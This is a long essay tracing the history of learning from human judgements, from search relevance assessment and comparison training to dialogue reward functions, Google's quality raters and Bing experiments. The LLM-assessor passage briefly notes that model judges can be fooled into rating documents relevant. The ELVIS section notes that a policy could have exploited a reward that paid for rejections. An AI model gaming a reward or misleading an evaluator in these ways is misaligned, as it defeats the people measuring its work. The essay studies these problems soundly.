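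This matters when people contradict themselves. Fuhr objected that if two documents with the same representation receive different judgements, no vector can satisfy both and the procedure never settles. He also doubted that a vector that sorted the judged documents perfectly would do well on new ones. Thurstone and Bradley had dealt with inconsistency decades earlier by treating each choice as partly random, but Fuhr's 1989 paper cites neither. Both Fuhr and Wong's group took their procedures from pattern recognition, the study of how to sort things such as handwritten characters into classes. This suggests that retrieval researchers arrived at learning from comparisons independently of the psychologists.

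They also had few real comparisons to learn from. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues noted in *Here or There* (2008) that researchers usually inferred preferences from absolute judgements, assuming that people would prefer any relevant document to any irrelevant one.

### Language models as assessors

Assessors are slow and expensive, even with pooling, and since 2023 researchers have argued over whether language models can replace them. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft collected careful feedback from real searchers, chose a model and a prompt that agreed with it, and used the model to label documents in bulk. The model was as accurate as human labellers and as good at identifying the best systems and the hardest queries. However, simple paraphrases of the prompt changed its accuracy unpredictably,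 so the researchers still needed trustworthy human labels to check the model's labels.

The argument intensified after TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from documents that a search system finds. A preliminary analysis by Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues, some of them leading experts on evaluation, strongly implied that models could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, replied that this claim "does not withstand scrutiny". They said that a paper they had co-written with Guglielmo Faggioli and others had reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence nearly two years earlier, and that nobody had yet addressed the concerns it raised. They objected to replacing people altogether, but Dietz has also worked on using models to judge documents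 against separate criteria, the approach used in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025).

A language model that agrees closely with people on average can still be an unreliable assessor, because many search systems now use language models to rank documents. If a company uses the same model for both jobs and it misclassifies an irrelevant page as relevant, the model will put the page at the top and then mark it as relevant. The company sees an excellent score and has no way to notice the mistake. A more accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, but the company would still need people to find the rest.

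Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, found signs of a related problem with human judgements that researchers had used for years. They repeated Voorhees's experiment on a popular TREC collection from 2019, with two new assessors for each topic. The overlap was only 0.15, probably in part because the queries did not include a description of what the searcher wanted. The order of the systems was again stable overall, with a tau of 0.897. (They list 0.890 for Voorhees's study, lower than NIST's figure.) But some systems fell sharply under the new judgements, often commercial language models or rankers trained to imitate them.

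Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original judgements, the new assessors scored about 0.81, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be better at guessing the original assessors' opinions.

Marwah Alaofi and colleagues reported in 2024 that model assessors can be fooled into labelling a document as relevant, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines their tendency to rate documents too highly. If a model overrates every document equally, the ranking of the systems stays the same, as it does with a lenient human assessor. But if it overrates the kind of text that one system tends to rank highly, that system gains an unfair advantage that averaging over more topics will not remove.

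## Learning to score moves and sentences from human judgement, 1987 to 2002

From the late 1980s, researchers fitted scoring functions to human judgement for programs that had to decide what to do next, such as which backgammon move to play or how to word a question to a caller. For most of these programs, people judged the options and a model learned to predict their judgements, which are the first two steps of RLHF. The program then chose the option with the highest score. One exception, a telephone email reader at AT&T, also used the third step, reinforcement learning.

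### An expert's choice of move

A game program typically scores positions with an evaluation function and moves to the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects its choice, so in 1987 Paul Utgoff and Sharad Saxena proposed the preference predicate, a test that takes two positions and returns "true" if the first is better.

An expert can supply the training data just by playing. If the expert could move to position B, C or D and chooses C, the program infers that C is better than B and that C is better than D. In Utgoff's later work a position's score was a weighted sum of its features, so each inference became a condition on the weights, w:

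w · (features of C − features of B) > 0

The program changed the weights whenever they broke a condition, much as Wong and Yao corrected a search query. One test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. After consulting a simulated expert 31 times, the program could solve the five-disc version in the fewest possible moves. A program that learned only from its own estimates of the remaining distance never did.

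Learning to score moves from human judgement goes back at least to the 1960s, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from experts' recorded moves. For each feature of a position, Samuel counted how often the expert's move gave a higher value than a rejected move and how often it gave a lower one. A feature that was higher 70 times and lower 30 times got a weight of (70 − 30)/100, or 0.4.

Gerald Tesauro's work on backgammon started with absolute ratings. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski (1987) trained a network on positions that a human expert had scored. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro (1989) gave two reasons for switching to comparisons. First, an expert who scores moves has to score the hopeless ones too, because a network that never sees bad moves tends to score everything highly. Second,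 experts pick from the best few moves without thinking in scores. Tesauro therefore recorded his own choices in 400 games he played against himself.

The new network took two positions as input and learned to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. An ordinary network trained this way might choose a different position when the input order was swapped, or rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented both faults by building the network from two halves with the same weights, except that the second half's contribution had the opposite sign. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended on the difference between the two numbers. Swapping the positions therefore reversed the output exactly, and cycles were impossible because numbers always have a consistent order.

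With the logistic output unit standard at the time, this design is the Bradley–Terry formula with a network supplying the scores. Tesauro cited no work on paired comparison, so he probably arrived at it independently. RankNet had the same structure in 2005, and Bradley–Terry reward models have it today.

Comparisons produced a better player with a much smaller network:

| Measure | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
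|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's move in general positions | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool, a commercial program | 59% | 64% |
| Games won against Tesauro | 35% | 42% |
| Weights in the network for general positions | 8,000 | 300 |

The older network had also made a terrible blunder about once every two games. The new one blundered less often, and when it did, Tesauro could usually see why. Training on comparisons may not explain all of the improvement, because the new network was also trained on about 20 moves for each position, while the older one was trained on three or four.

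Tesauro's program learned a scoring function from human comparisons, but it had no policy to train. It scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned mostly without human judgement, by playing against itself. According to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, one purpose was to compare that approach with training on an expert's examples. A program can learn backgammon from self-play because every game ends in a win or a loss. Sentences have no such result, so a program that writes them still needs people to judge its output.

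### RankBoost

By the late 1990s there was a general method for learning to rank almost anything from comparisons. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 1998) presented RankBoost, which uses boosting to combine many crude rules into one accurate rule. *Learning to Order Things*, by Cohen, Schapire and Singer, had described an earlier method from AT&T Labs that learned which of two items should come first, then looked for an order that agreed with as many of those preferences as possible. Finding the best order is too hard to do exactly for long lists, and RankBoost avoids this step by giving each item a score.

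A crude rule might give a film 1 if a certain viewer rated it above three stars and 0 otherwise. RankBoost starts with a set of pairs in which one item should rank above the other, and gives each pair a weight. It then repeats three operations:

1. It looks for the crude rule that best orders the pairs, taking their weights into account.
2. It adds that rule to the scoring function, with more influence the more reliable the rule is.
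3. It raises the weights of the pairs that the rule got wrong and lowers the weights of those it got right, so that the next rule concentrates on the mistakes.

Suppose ten pairs have equal weight, and the best rule orders six correctly, orders two wrongly and ties on two. One version of the algorithm sets the rule's influence to half the natural logarithm of 6/2, or about 0.55. After the update, each wrongly ordered pair counts three times as much as each correctly ordered one. An item's final score is the sum of the influences of the rules that gave it a 1.

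RankBoost is designed to minimise the sum of e^−(winner's score − loser's score) over all pairs, while a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained to minimise the sum of ln(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)). The two penalties are almost equal when the winner is well ahead, but if the winner is 3 points behind, RankBoost's penalty is about 20 and the reward model's is about 3. RankBoost therefore gives much more weight to badly misordered pairs, which is a disadvantage if the rater made a mistake.

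RankBoost can give some comparisons more weight than others from the start, whereas the basic Bradley–Terry model ignores how strong a preference is. RankBoost also accepts comparisons that contradict each other, although its final scores cannot satisfy them all.

Freund and colleagues tested RankBoost on data from a film recommendation service, where 61,625 people had given about 2.8 million ratings to 1,628 films. For each person in the test, RankBoost learned from half of the films that person had rated and predicted the order of the other half, using other viewers' ratings as its crude rules. It used only the order of the ratings, because viewers use the scale differently. It did better than regression and a nearest-neighbour method on all four measures of accuracy, and better than vector similarity once it had more than 200 other viewers to learn from.

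RankBoost covers only the second step of RLHF. It needs someone else to supply the comparisons, and another program to act on the scores.

### SPoT, a trainable sentence planner

Marilyn Walker, a researcher at AT&T Labs, used RankBoost to choose sentences for an automated telephone travel agent. In *SPoT* (2001), Walker, Rambow and Rogati thanked Robert Schapire, one of RankBoost's inventors, for his help, so the link between their work and his is certain in this case.

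The travel agent had to check what it had heard while asking for more. For example, it might need to confirm that the caller was flying from Newark to Dallas on 1 September and also ask for a departure time. Most systems of the time filled in fixed templates, which were hard to write and maintain for every combination of facts. Researchers on text generation had written rules for combining clauses, but such rules could interact in unexpected ways, which is probably why dialogue systems had not adopted them. Walker and colleagues instead let a simple program combine the clauses almost at random and trained a second program to pick the best result. They built and used SPoT as follows:

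1. They took 100 sets of things to say, called text plans, from 25 dialogues.
2. For each text plan, a generator produced up to 20 sentence plans by merging clauses, joining them with "and", turning them into relative clauses or separating them with full stops. This gave 1,868 sentence plans in all.
3. Two expert judges read each result in the context of its dialogue and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the two ratings.
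4. They turned the ratings into comparisons between sentence plans for the same text plan. Twenty plans give up to 190 pairs, but the researchers dropped the ties.
5. RankBoost learned a scoring function from the comparisons, using 3,291 features of the sentences' structure.
6. For a new text plan, SPoT generated a fresh set of sentence plans, scored them and used the one with the highest score.

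In the Newark example, the judges gave the top rating of 5 to a version that put everything into one question, and a 2 to a version that began "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." before asking its question. SPoT scored the two versions 0.85 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rules were fairly easy to read. Starting with a confirmation raised the raw score by 0.94, while having two or more pronouns, including any that appeared in the grammatical analysis but weren't spoken, lowered it by 0.85. A third pronoun lowered it by another 0.34.

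Walker and colleagues tested SPoT on text plans left out of its training data. The sentence plans it chose had an average human rating of 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the best available plans and 2.76 for plans picked at random. SPoT therefore achieved about 87 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice. They describe its choices as 5 per cent worse than the best, which is the gap of 0.26 divided by 5.

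These ratings came from the same two judges who had supplied the training data, so SPoT might only have learned their personal tastes. Walker and colleagues therefore asked 60 other people to rate different wordings. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between SPoT's choices and either the two judges' favourites or the output of AT&T's own templates. Engineers had refined those templates over a long period, while the judgements behind SPoT took about three person-days. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the systems were equally good, but SPoT clearly beat two sets of hand-written rules.

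SPoT had the first two steps of RLHF in nearly their modern form. People rated the system's own outputs, and a model learned from comparisons between outputs for the same input. Comparing outputs this way avoided the problem Fuhr had met when he predicted absolute ratings in search. But the generator never learned, so it kept producing bad sentences for the ranker to reject. Language-model developers use the same method, called best-of-n sampling, when they generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. It is slower than using a trained policy, because the system has to generate many answers for every one it uses. It is also safer, because the ranker's mistakes can only affect the choice among a few options, which in SPoT were all grammatically valid.

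### PARADISE and satisfied callers

In the 1990s, researchers comparing whole dialogue systems had many measures to choose from, and these often disagreed. For example, a phone system for train timetables that checks every detail makes fewer mistakes, but its calls may last twice as long. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' ratings to decide how much each measure should count.

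Each caller completes a task and fills in a satisfaction survey. The researchers then use linear regression to find the weights with which task success and various costs best predict the survey result:

performance = α × task success − (w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + …)

The costs can include the length of the call and the number of utterances spent fixing misunderstandings. Each measure enters the formula as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and utterances are comparable. Task success is the share of details, such as the destination, that the caller and the system exchanged correctly, adjusted for the share they would get right by chance. If they get 79.5 per cent right and would get 7.9 per cent right by chance, the adjusted figure is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or about 0.78.

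Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for two timetable systems. System A checked each detail with a separate question and got more details right, while System B worked its checks into its next question and needed fewer repairs. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and call length added nothing. System B averaged 0.44 and System A −0.44, but with eight callers per system the difference was not quite statistically significant.

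Once the researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without asking callers. A reward model serves the same purpose, and PARADISE had the first two steps of RLHF in a simple form. It used absolute ratings instead of comparisons, and like Fuhr's retrieval function it relied on a short list of hand-picked measures. Walker and colleagues intended it for evaluation and warned against applying one system's weights to another without further tests.

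*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of PARADISE on three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train timetables. When researchers fitted the weights on one system and tested them on another, the predictions were much better for the timetables than for the dialling. The method also could not tell different groups of users apart. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers by then used PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods, because chatbots had become too complex for it.

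### ELVIS learns from its callers

Walker's second use for PARADISE was in reinforcement learning. Since at least 1993 she had thought a dialogue system could learn its behaviour this way, but she did not know what to reward. Systems that confirm everything take more effort to use without necessarily completing more tasks. Satisfaction alone does not measure whether callers got what they needed. Other researchers wrote the reward themselves. One pair planned a programming tutor whose reward would depend on how quickly students responded, reasoning that slow responses meant a heavy mental load.

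Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used a fitted PARADISE function as the reward instead. The system was ELVIS, which read people their email over the phone. It had three kinds of choice to make:

- It could tell callers what to say at each point, or let them take the lead.
- It could summarise a folder by sender and subject, by whichever of these was more informative, or by whichever the caller asked for.
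- When several messages matched a request, it could read out the first one, only list them, or list them and tell the caller how to choose.

First, ELVIS made these choices at random in 219 dialogues, from 73 people who each called three times. After each call, the person said whether they had completed the task and answered survey questions about things like ease of use and pace. Walker added up the answers to get a satisfaction score of up to 40.

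Next, she fitted the reward function. With every measure in standard deviations, it was

performance = 0.27 × task completion + 0.54 × speech recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

A rejection was ELVIS telling the caller that it had not understood. The function explained 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in dialogues left out of the fitting. The sign of the last term is odd because, all else being equal, ELVIS earned more reward when it failed to understand people. This may be a side effect of the recognition measure, which also took rejections into account. A policy free to reject speech might have learned to ask callers to repeat themselves needlessly, but ELVIS followed a fixed rule for rejections, so it had little opportunity to learn this.

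The third step was reinforcement learning. Walker divided the dialogues into 18 states, which recorded things like how far the caller had got with the task. She gave each dialogue its predicted performance as a reward at the end and used the logs to estimate how often each choice led to each later state. The value of a choice was the average value of the states that followed it, assuming ELVIS chose as well as possible from then on. For example, if a choice led half the time to a state worth 0.6 and half to one worth 0.2, it was worth 0.4. The best policy was to tell callers what to say and to read out the first matching message. For summaries, the best choice depended on the stage of the call, but throughout the call Walker used the one with the highest average value.

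Six new people then made 18 calls to ELVIS with the learned policy. Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, a statistically significant difference, even though the calls took about a minute longer. However, Walker compared the learned policy with random choices, not an expert's design. In the first round, callers whom ELVIS told what to say had already averaged 28.9, which accounts for about a third of the gain. The rest could reflect the other choices or the preferences of the six new callers. Walker acknowledged that ordinary experiments could probably have compared so few options.

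ELVIS therefore had all three steps of RLHF 17 years before Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons. But its reward model was much more limited. Walker used it to score only the 219 calls whose ratings she had fitted it to, and scoring new calls would have been difficult because someone had to check by hand how well ELVIS had recognised the caller's words.

Within about a year, Walker worked on both a reward function used to train a policy and a ranker that learned from comparisons of sentences the system had generated. Together these included most of the elements that Christiano and colleagues later combined, but neither paper suggests using the ranker as a reward.

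### NJFun and measured success

Walker also worked on NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, which learned in a similar way but had no reward model. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) identified 42 situations in which experts disagreed about what the system should do. In some, NJFun could ask an open question, such as "How may I help you?", or a narrower one, and in others it could confirm what it had heard or move on. With two options in each situation, there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

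Fifty-four AT&T employees took part in training, and another 21 tested the result. Each had six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning, so there were at most 324 training dialogues and 126 test dialogues. This was enough data because each call provided evidence about every situation that came up in it, and that evidence applied to all the policies that made the same choice there. The researchers therefore did not have to test whole policies.

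At the end of each call, NJFun asked the caller to say "good", "so-so" or "bad". Singh and colleagues optimized for task completion instead, and the learned policy raised the completion rate. NJFun had the third step of RLHF and collected ratings, but it needed no model to predict them because the researchers could tell from the experiment itself whether a caller had succeeded. Other researchers of the period also worked without a reward model, but they had people reward the agent directly.

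Walker pointed out that using task completion as the reward would not have distinguished between ELVIS's strategies, because people could finish their tasks with any of them.

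## Choosing between versions of a search engine, 2000 onwards

A search company seldom knows whether someone who typed "olympics" wanted the medal table, the news or the history of the games, so it cannot count successes the way NJFun's designers could when they checked whether a caller had found a winery that was open in the morning. It cannot rely on its engineers' instincts either. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were designed to improve, and cites an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009, of which only about 10 per cent led to changes. Search companies therefore show proposed changes to paid raters, test them on a small share of real users, or both.

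### The rater programme

Raters checked search results before Google existed in its present form. Search Engine Land's *Google & Human Quality Reviews* mentions a programme at WebCrawler, a 1990s search engine, and reports that all the major engines used human reviewers. Google advertised publicly for quality raters in 2004. In June 2005 Henk van Ess published details of their work, using the name "Google Secret Evaluation Lab" for what Google called the Rater Hub.

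The programme became better known in 2008, when Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, described it to the entrepreneur Anand Rajaraman. *How Google Measures Search Quality* (Tunkelang, 2008) summarised the conversation. Raters scored the results that different ranking algorithms gave for randomly selected queries, and Google judged quality by those scores instead of by clicks. Tunkelang recognised this as the Cranfield method, which uses fixed queries and human judgements of relevance.

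The resemblance was probably inherited, because some of the same people worked in both places. Pandu Nayak, then a vice president of search at Google, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company (United States District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). He led the team responsible for ranking and had taught information retrieval at Stanford for many years.

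Google has long used thousands of raters. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Has 10,000 Human Evaluators* reports that Marissa Mayer, a Google executive, gave that figure at a conference in Seattle, and that it surprised people in the trade. Nayak put the number at about 16,000 in 2023. Raters cannot promote or remove a page. Google uses their ratings to help decide between versions of its ranking system, and has also trained parts of that system on the ratings.

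### From an idea to a launch

Huffman (2008), who ran search evaluation at Google, explained in *Search evaluation at Google* why the company distrusted anecdotes. Almost any change helps some searches and harms others, so a change should be judged by its overall effect on a representative sample. Huffman imagined an engineer with the silly idea of moving every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places. The engineer could still bring several queries for which this improved the results.

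Choosing the sample is difficult. In one case, engineers wanted Google to treat more words as synonyms. Evaluators first counted every affected query equally, and the change looked quite positive. They then gave more weight to queries where the change was likely to matter more to users, such as those with new results in the top three places, and found that the change went much too far. In Chinese, for example, it had made "small" and "big" synonyms.

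The two samples can favor different versions. Suppose a new version improves the results for 80 queries by swapping the ninth and tenth, and worsens them for 20 by replacing the first three. If every query counts equally, the new version wins by 80 to 20. If queries with changes at the top count ten times as much, it loses by 200 to 80.

*How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes a typical rating task. Google picks a few hundred queries and shows a group of raters two sets of results for each, one from the current system and one from the proposed version. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider whether the instructions are clear and the pictures helpful. The rater also checks whether the author has cooking credentials or good reviews elsewhere. Google calls this a side-by-side test, but the raters evaluate every page in both sets,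 so the task includes absolute ratings as well as a comparison. In other tasks, Google has shown raters only one set of results or a single result.

Google's raters follow public guidelines of more than 160 pages and have to pass a test on them before they start. Google revises the guidelines when it finds a problem in its results or in the ratings. In 2017 it added detailed examples of hoaxes and misleading pages, and in 2020 it added advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is a useful result.

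Google also runs live experiments on a small percentage of its users. Engineers look at whether people click on a new feature or scroll past it, and whether it slows the page down. For a change to Google's "related searches", Huffman proposed both a live experiment to measure how often people clicked on each suggestion and a rater test to find out whether the suggestions were appropriate and useful.

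Engineers and managers weigh the results and decide whether to launch. In 2019, according to Sullivan, Google ran 62,937 side-by-side tests and more than 17,000 live experiments, and it launched more than 3,600 changes. It had launched just over 450 changes in 2007. The 2019 figures work out to about 17 side-by-side tests and nearly five live experiments per launch.

### The information satisfaction score

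Google's most important measure of search quality is information satisfaction, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100. Raters judge how well each result answers a query and how reliable its source is. Google combines these judgements into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into a score for the whole sample. Each year, the search team sets a goal for improving IS.

A version of the score discussed at the trial covers the top five positions. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) lists their weights as 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. If the score is a simple weighted average, the first result gets about 44 per cent of the total weight and the fifth about 9 per cent.

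To give the court a sense of the scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. The drop is small for such a popular site because the score is an average over many queries. Wikipedia isn't needed for most of them, and when it is missing, another page moves up.

Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, measured Google's lead over Bing at 3.9 IS points, nearly eight times the estimated loss from removing Wikipedia from Google's results. Oard, who testified for the government, thought the true gap was smaller because Google had trained on IS ratings and Bing had not, which he called "teaching to the test". Raters also saw the results as they would appear on a phone, while the two engines were comparable on desktop computers, according to an internal Google document from 2020.

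Even the way Google copied Bing's results could change the outcome. In one type of test, Google's copy of Bing's page did not use the searcher's location, which made Google look much better. In another, both engines used the location, but raters saw Bing's maps and listings next to Google's plain links. Most of these problems would cancel out when Google compared two of its own versions under the same conditions. The effect of training on the ratings might not cancel out, because one version could have learned more from them than the other.

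Nayak described the guidelines as Google's "product spec", meaning a statement of what the search engine should be. Raters therefore try to apply Google's definition of a good result on behalf of searchers, rather than report their own tastes. This means Google could change its IS score by rewriting the guidelines, without changing any search results.

### What raters miss

Google's staff knew the score was a proxy. Oard quotes an internal document from 2021 that tells employees to treat IS as "an approximation of user utility" and advises them to look for real value to users, with support from other measures.

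According to other internal documents, raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular something is. They also undervalue recent pages when the searcher wants something new, sometimes because they don't know what was happening at the time of the search. On the day of the terrorist attack in Nice, for example, people who searched for "nice pictures" mainly wanted news and photographs from the city. A rater without that context could easily have preferred pretty landscapes.

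Averaging over more raters does not remove a bias that most of them share, so every version that promotes recent pages is still at a disadvantage.

### Asking which page is better

Part of the disagreement between raters comes from the grading scale. In *Here or There*, Carterette and colleagues tested whether people would be quicker and more consistent if they compared two pages instead of grading them one at a time.

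Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages worked on 51 queries from the logs of Live Search, the company's search engine at the time. Most of the queries were vague, such as "binghamton" or "soda pop and oral hygiene". For each one, the researchers took the top five pages from Google, Yahoo and Live Search, which gave an average of about 12 different pages. The assessors used three methods, with different queries for each:

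- They rated one page at a time as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect.
- They saw two pages and chose the better one, with no option to call it a tie.
- They chose the better page and could add that it was "definitely" better.

The absolute ratings were inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale. When one assessor rated a page "good", a second did the same only 29 per cent of the time and was more likely to call it "fair".

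To compare the methods fairly, Carterette and colleagues converted the absolute ratings into preferences, treating equal ratings as a coin toss. A second assessor agreed with these inferred preferences about 66 per cent of the time and with direct preferences about 76 per cent.

The coin tosses could explain this gap, since two tosses match only half the time. Carterette and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if assessors agreed more often on the tied pairs. Direct preferences remained significantly more consistent until agreement on the ties reached about 70 per cent, and inferred preferences were more consistent only when it passed 80 per cent. Such high agreement is unlikely, because the assessors agreed on only about 76 per cent of direct comparisons overall, and pages with equal ratings should be harder than average to tell apart.

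Comparisons were also faster, with a median time of 2.87 seconds, compared with 6.33 seconds for an absolute rating. Some of the difference arose because the winner of each comparison stayed on the screen for the next one, so the assessor had already read it. But even when a page appeared for the first time, the median was only 3.89 seconds.

The drawback of pairwise comparison is that it requires more judgments. Fifteen pages require 15 absolute ratings, but comparing every pair requires 105 comparisons. At the median speeds, the ratings take about a minute and a half and the comparisons about five minutes.

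Most of those comparisons were unnecessary. When an assessor preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C more than 99 per cent of the time, so they could sort the pages without comparing every pair. Assessors could also mark a page as bad, which removed it from later comparisons. Together, these shortcuts reduced the comparisons needed for 15 pages to about 40.

If the only aim is to learn which search engine is better, the number of comparisons needed falls to about one per page. The researchers did this by choosing the most informative pairs first and stopping once the remaining pairs could not change the winner. But a company that also wants to train a ranking system may need the comparisons that this method skips.

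Each person's preferences were highly consistent, which supports using the Bradley–Terry model, since it cannot represent cyclic preferences. But different people disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. The study was also small, and its assessors were specialists judging other people's queries.

A follow-up suggested that direct preferences have practical drawbacks. For *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments*, Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle (2008) had assessors compare up to 50 government web pages for each of 50 topics. They relied on the earlier consistency result to avoid showing all 1,225 pairs per topic, but still warned that the work could become tiring and that this may have caused errors. They then trained one ranking system on the preferences and another on labels of relevant or not relevant. The preferences took many more judgements to collect, but the system trained on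 them did only slightly better in a test on the top ten results, ordering 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 58 per cent for the system trained on labels and 48 per cent for a random ranking.

### How much better

The option to say "definitely" was less successful. When one assessor called a page definitely better, a second assessor who saw the same pair also called it definitely better only 13 to 25 per cent of the time. The second assessor usually chose the same page but without saying "definitely".

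The word "definitely" still carried some information. The counts in Carterette and colleagues imply that a second assessor picked the same page 81 to 87 per cent of the time if the first had used the word, and about 72 per cent otherwise. People seem to know roughly when a choice is clear, but they differ on how clear it must be before they say "definitely".

Most reward models ignore the strength of a preference, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who slightly prefers a good outcome to a mediocre one shouldn't take much risk to get it, while someone with a strong preference might. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose inferring the strength of a preference from signals that raters give without being asked, such as how quickly they choose.

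Suppose a rater takes 1.2 seconds to choose A over B and 2.3 seconds to choose C over D. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training pushes A's score above B's and C's above D's. ResponseRank also pushes the gap between A and B to be larger than the gap between C and D, because quick choices tend to be clear ones. It compares times only within a group, such as one rater's judgements, since some raters are slow at everything. It also uses only the order of the times, so an interruption such as a phone call has a limited effect.

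In tests on artificial data, ResponseRank matched the results of Bradley–Terry training with only 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons, but a formula generated the response times. The tests on language models used agreement between raters instead of response times to measure preference strength. Real raters may also hurry because they are bored or paid by the task, and a quick, careless choice would then look like a strong preference.

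### Letting searchers judge their own results

In *Evaluation by comparing result sets in context*, Thomas and Hawking (2006) asked searchers to judge the results of their own queries, so no rater had to guess what someone else wanted. The search page looked familiar but showed two panels of results side by side, from different engines or ranking methods. Searchers could choose the better panel or report no difference. The method also works for private collections, such as a person's own files, which no company could show to outside raters.

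*Live Web Search Experiments for the Rest of Us* (Jones, Hawking and Sankaranarayana, 2010) describes software that showed two search engines side by side and chose at random which appeared on the left. The researchers found no bias towards either side. They deliberately did not define "better", whereas Google takes more than 160 pages to define it. In the first experiment, 23 people entered 306 queries and stated 183 preferences. Their clicks tended to match these preferences, which was early evidence that clicks could be used in place of stated opinions.

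The panels carried no brand names, in case people favoured the engine they knew. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the results of their preferred engine slightly higher even when the labels were swapped or named an invented engine. This suggests they were responding to the results, not the name. But Schultz, in *Brand and its Effect on User Perception of Search*, reports a laboratory experiment with 32 people in which the brand affected how they evaluated an engine, and the size of the effect depended on the subject of the search.

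Keeping participants was a bigger problem. Jones and colleagues ran a three-month experiment in which one panel contained more spam than the other. Of the 23 participants, 19 submitted about four queries each, and only four used the tool for more than a day. One of those four entered more than 300 of the 549 queries, so the results depended heavily on one person. When the researchers asked people why they had stopped, one said "I forgot" and another didn't want to miss anything Google might find. Companies with millions of users have a large advantage in this kind of research because few people will change a daily habit to help a researcher.

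### The Bing bug

A live experiment needs no volunteers because it uses the search engine's existing users. By 2013 Bing was running about 200 experiments at once, according to *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013). The difficulty is deciding which user behaviour counts as success.

Bing executives' two main long-term goals were to increase Bing's share of all web searches and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug in one experiment gave users very poor results, queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue by over 30 per cent. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Choosing the version with more queries and revenue would therefore have meant launching the bug.

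To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the number of users can't show which version is better, because the company decides how many people get each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

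For example, suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If frustrated users later cut back to nine sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800. An experiment that counted only queries and ended before users cut back would have made the bug look like an improvement.

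Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. This measure is also a proxy, and it responds slowly because people take time to change their habits. For several of Bing's main measures, running an experiment longer did not make the estimates more precise. Kohavi and colleagues also had to assume that better results would attract new users in the long run, since their experiments could not measure that.

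Even a simple count of clicks can mislead. In another Bing experiment, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a result. The code slowed people down slightly, yet they appeared to click more. The likely reason is that the browser reports each click in a message sent as the user leaves the page, and some messages get lost if the browser moves on too quickly. The delay gave more of them time to arrive.

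A surprising rise in revenue can be a good sign. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same main title as the 2012 paper, Kohavi describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's advertisements. Within hours it set off an automatic alert for revenue that was too high, which usually means an error such as charging advertisers twice. This time revenue really had risen by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The team repeated the experiment several times before accepting the result.

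Bing could not have decided which of these two changes to keep by looking at revenue alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the book's opening chapter, that Bing weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user, partly because a company that looked only at revenue could end up covering its site with advertisements.

### Raters against clicks

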